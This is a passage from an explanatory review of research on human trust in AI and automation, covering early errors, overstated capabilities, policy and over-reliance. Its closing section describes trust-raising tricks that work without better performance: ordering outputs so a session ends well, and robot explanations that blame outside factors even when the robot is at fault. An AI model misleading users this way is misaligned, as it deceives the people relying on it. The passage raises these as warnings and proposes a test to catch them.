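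Early errors can still do harm at launch. Freel and colleagues measured trust once, just after the last image, so people who saw a late error had no chance to see the AI recover. Holland and Neyedli's participants, who rated their trust throughout, still trusted an aid less in the last block if it had started badly. Users who are free to stop using a system may also leave after an early mistake and never see the good performance that follows. A developer can reduce both risks by starting with tasks where errors do little damage and keeping users on them long enough to see a representative sample of the system's performance.

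Developers should also be honest about what the automation can do. A high reputation protects new users from the trap, which gives developers a reason to exaggerate, but the broken-promise result suggests that disappointed users may end up trusting the automation less than if they had heard no promise.

#### What can policy do?

Bashir and colleagues argue that governments should keep it easy for users to check AI systems and should set penalties for unsafe development above the extra cost of safety. Checking can mean verifying a chatbot's answer or looking up how regulators audited a system. These measures are better at maintaining a market that works well than at reviving one that nobody uses, unless the penalties also cover unsafe systems that nobody has adopted. Public test results could help an unused market to start, much as background results would help the pump operator.

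### When raising trust does harm

Efforts to raise trust can raise it too far. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. If 70% of an AI's diagnoses are right, a doctor who goes from low to high trust may avoid several mistakes but make several new ones, and whether decisions improve overall depends on how much harm each kind does. Programmes that aim to raise trust should count how often people reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because average trust or total use could rise while decisions got worse.

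Srinivasan and Thomason found that showing users reasons to doubt the AI when their trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. This did not interfere with the supporting explanations shown when trust was low, so a designer can address over-reliance and under-reliance at the same time.

Some ways of raising trust also work without any improvement in the automation, which makes them easy to abuse. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could arrange an AI's outputs so that a session ends with good ones. *When Robots Say No* describes a study in which a robot's explanations repaired trust best when they blamed outside factors, which gives designers a reason to use such explanations even when the robot is at fault. Wolczynski and colleagues told users that their AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial, but it actually withheld advice at random. A company could therefore make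 self-rated experts more receptive even if its AI can't predict when its advice will be useful.

Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people when an AI system is tracking their trust, and they oppose using this information to mislead users. Disclosure alone wouldn't protect users who don't understand how the system influences them. A stricter test is whether a method for raising trust would raise it just as much in an untrustworthy system. A sad face or a well-timed success would fail this test, but a long enough trial with all the results shown would pass, because the operator would lose trust in a bad controller.
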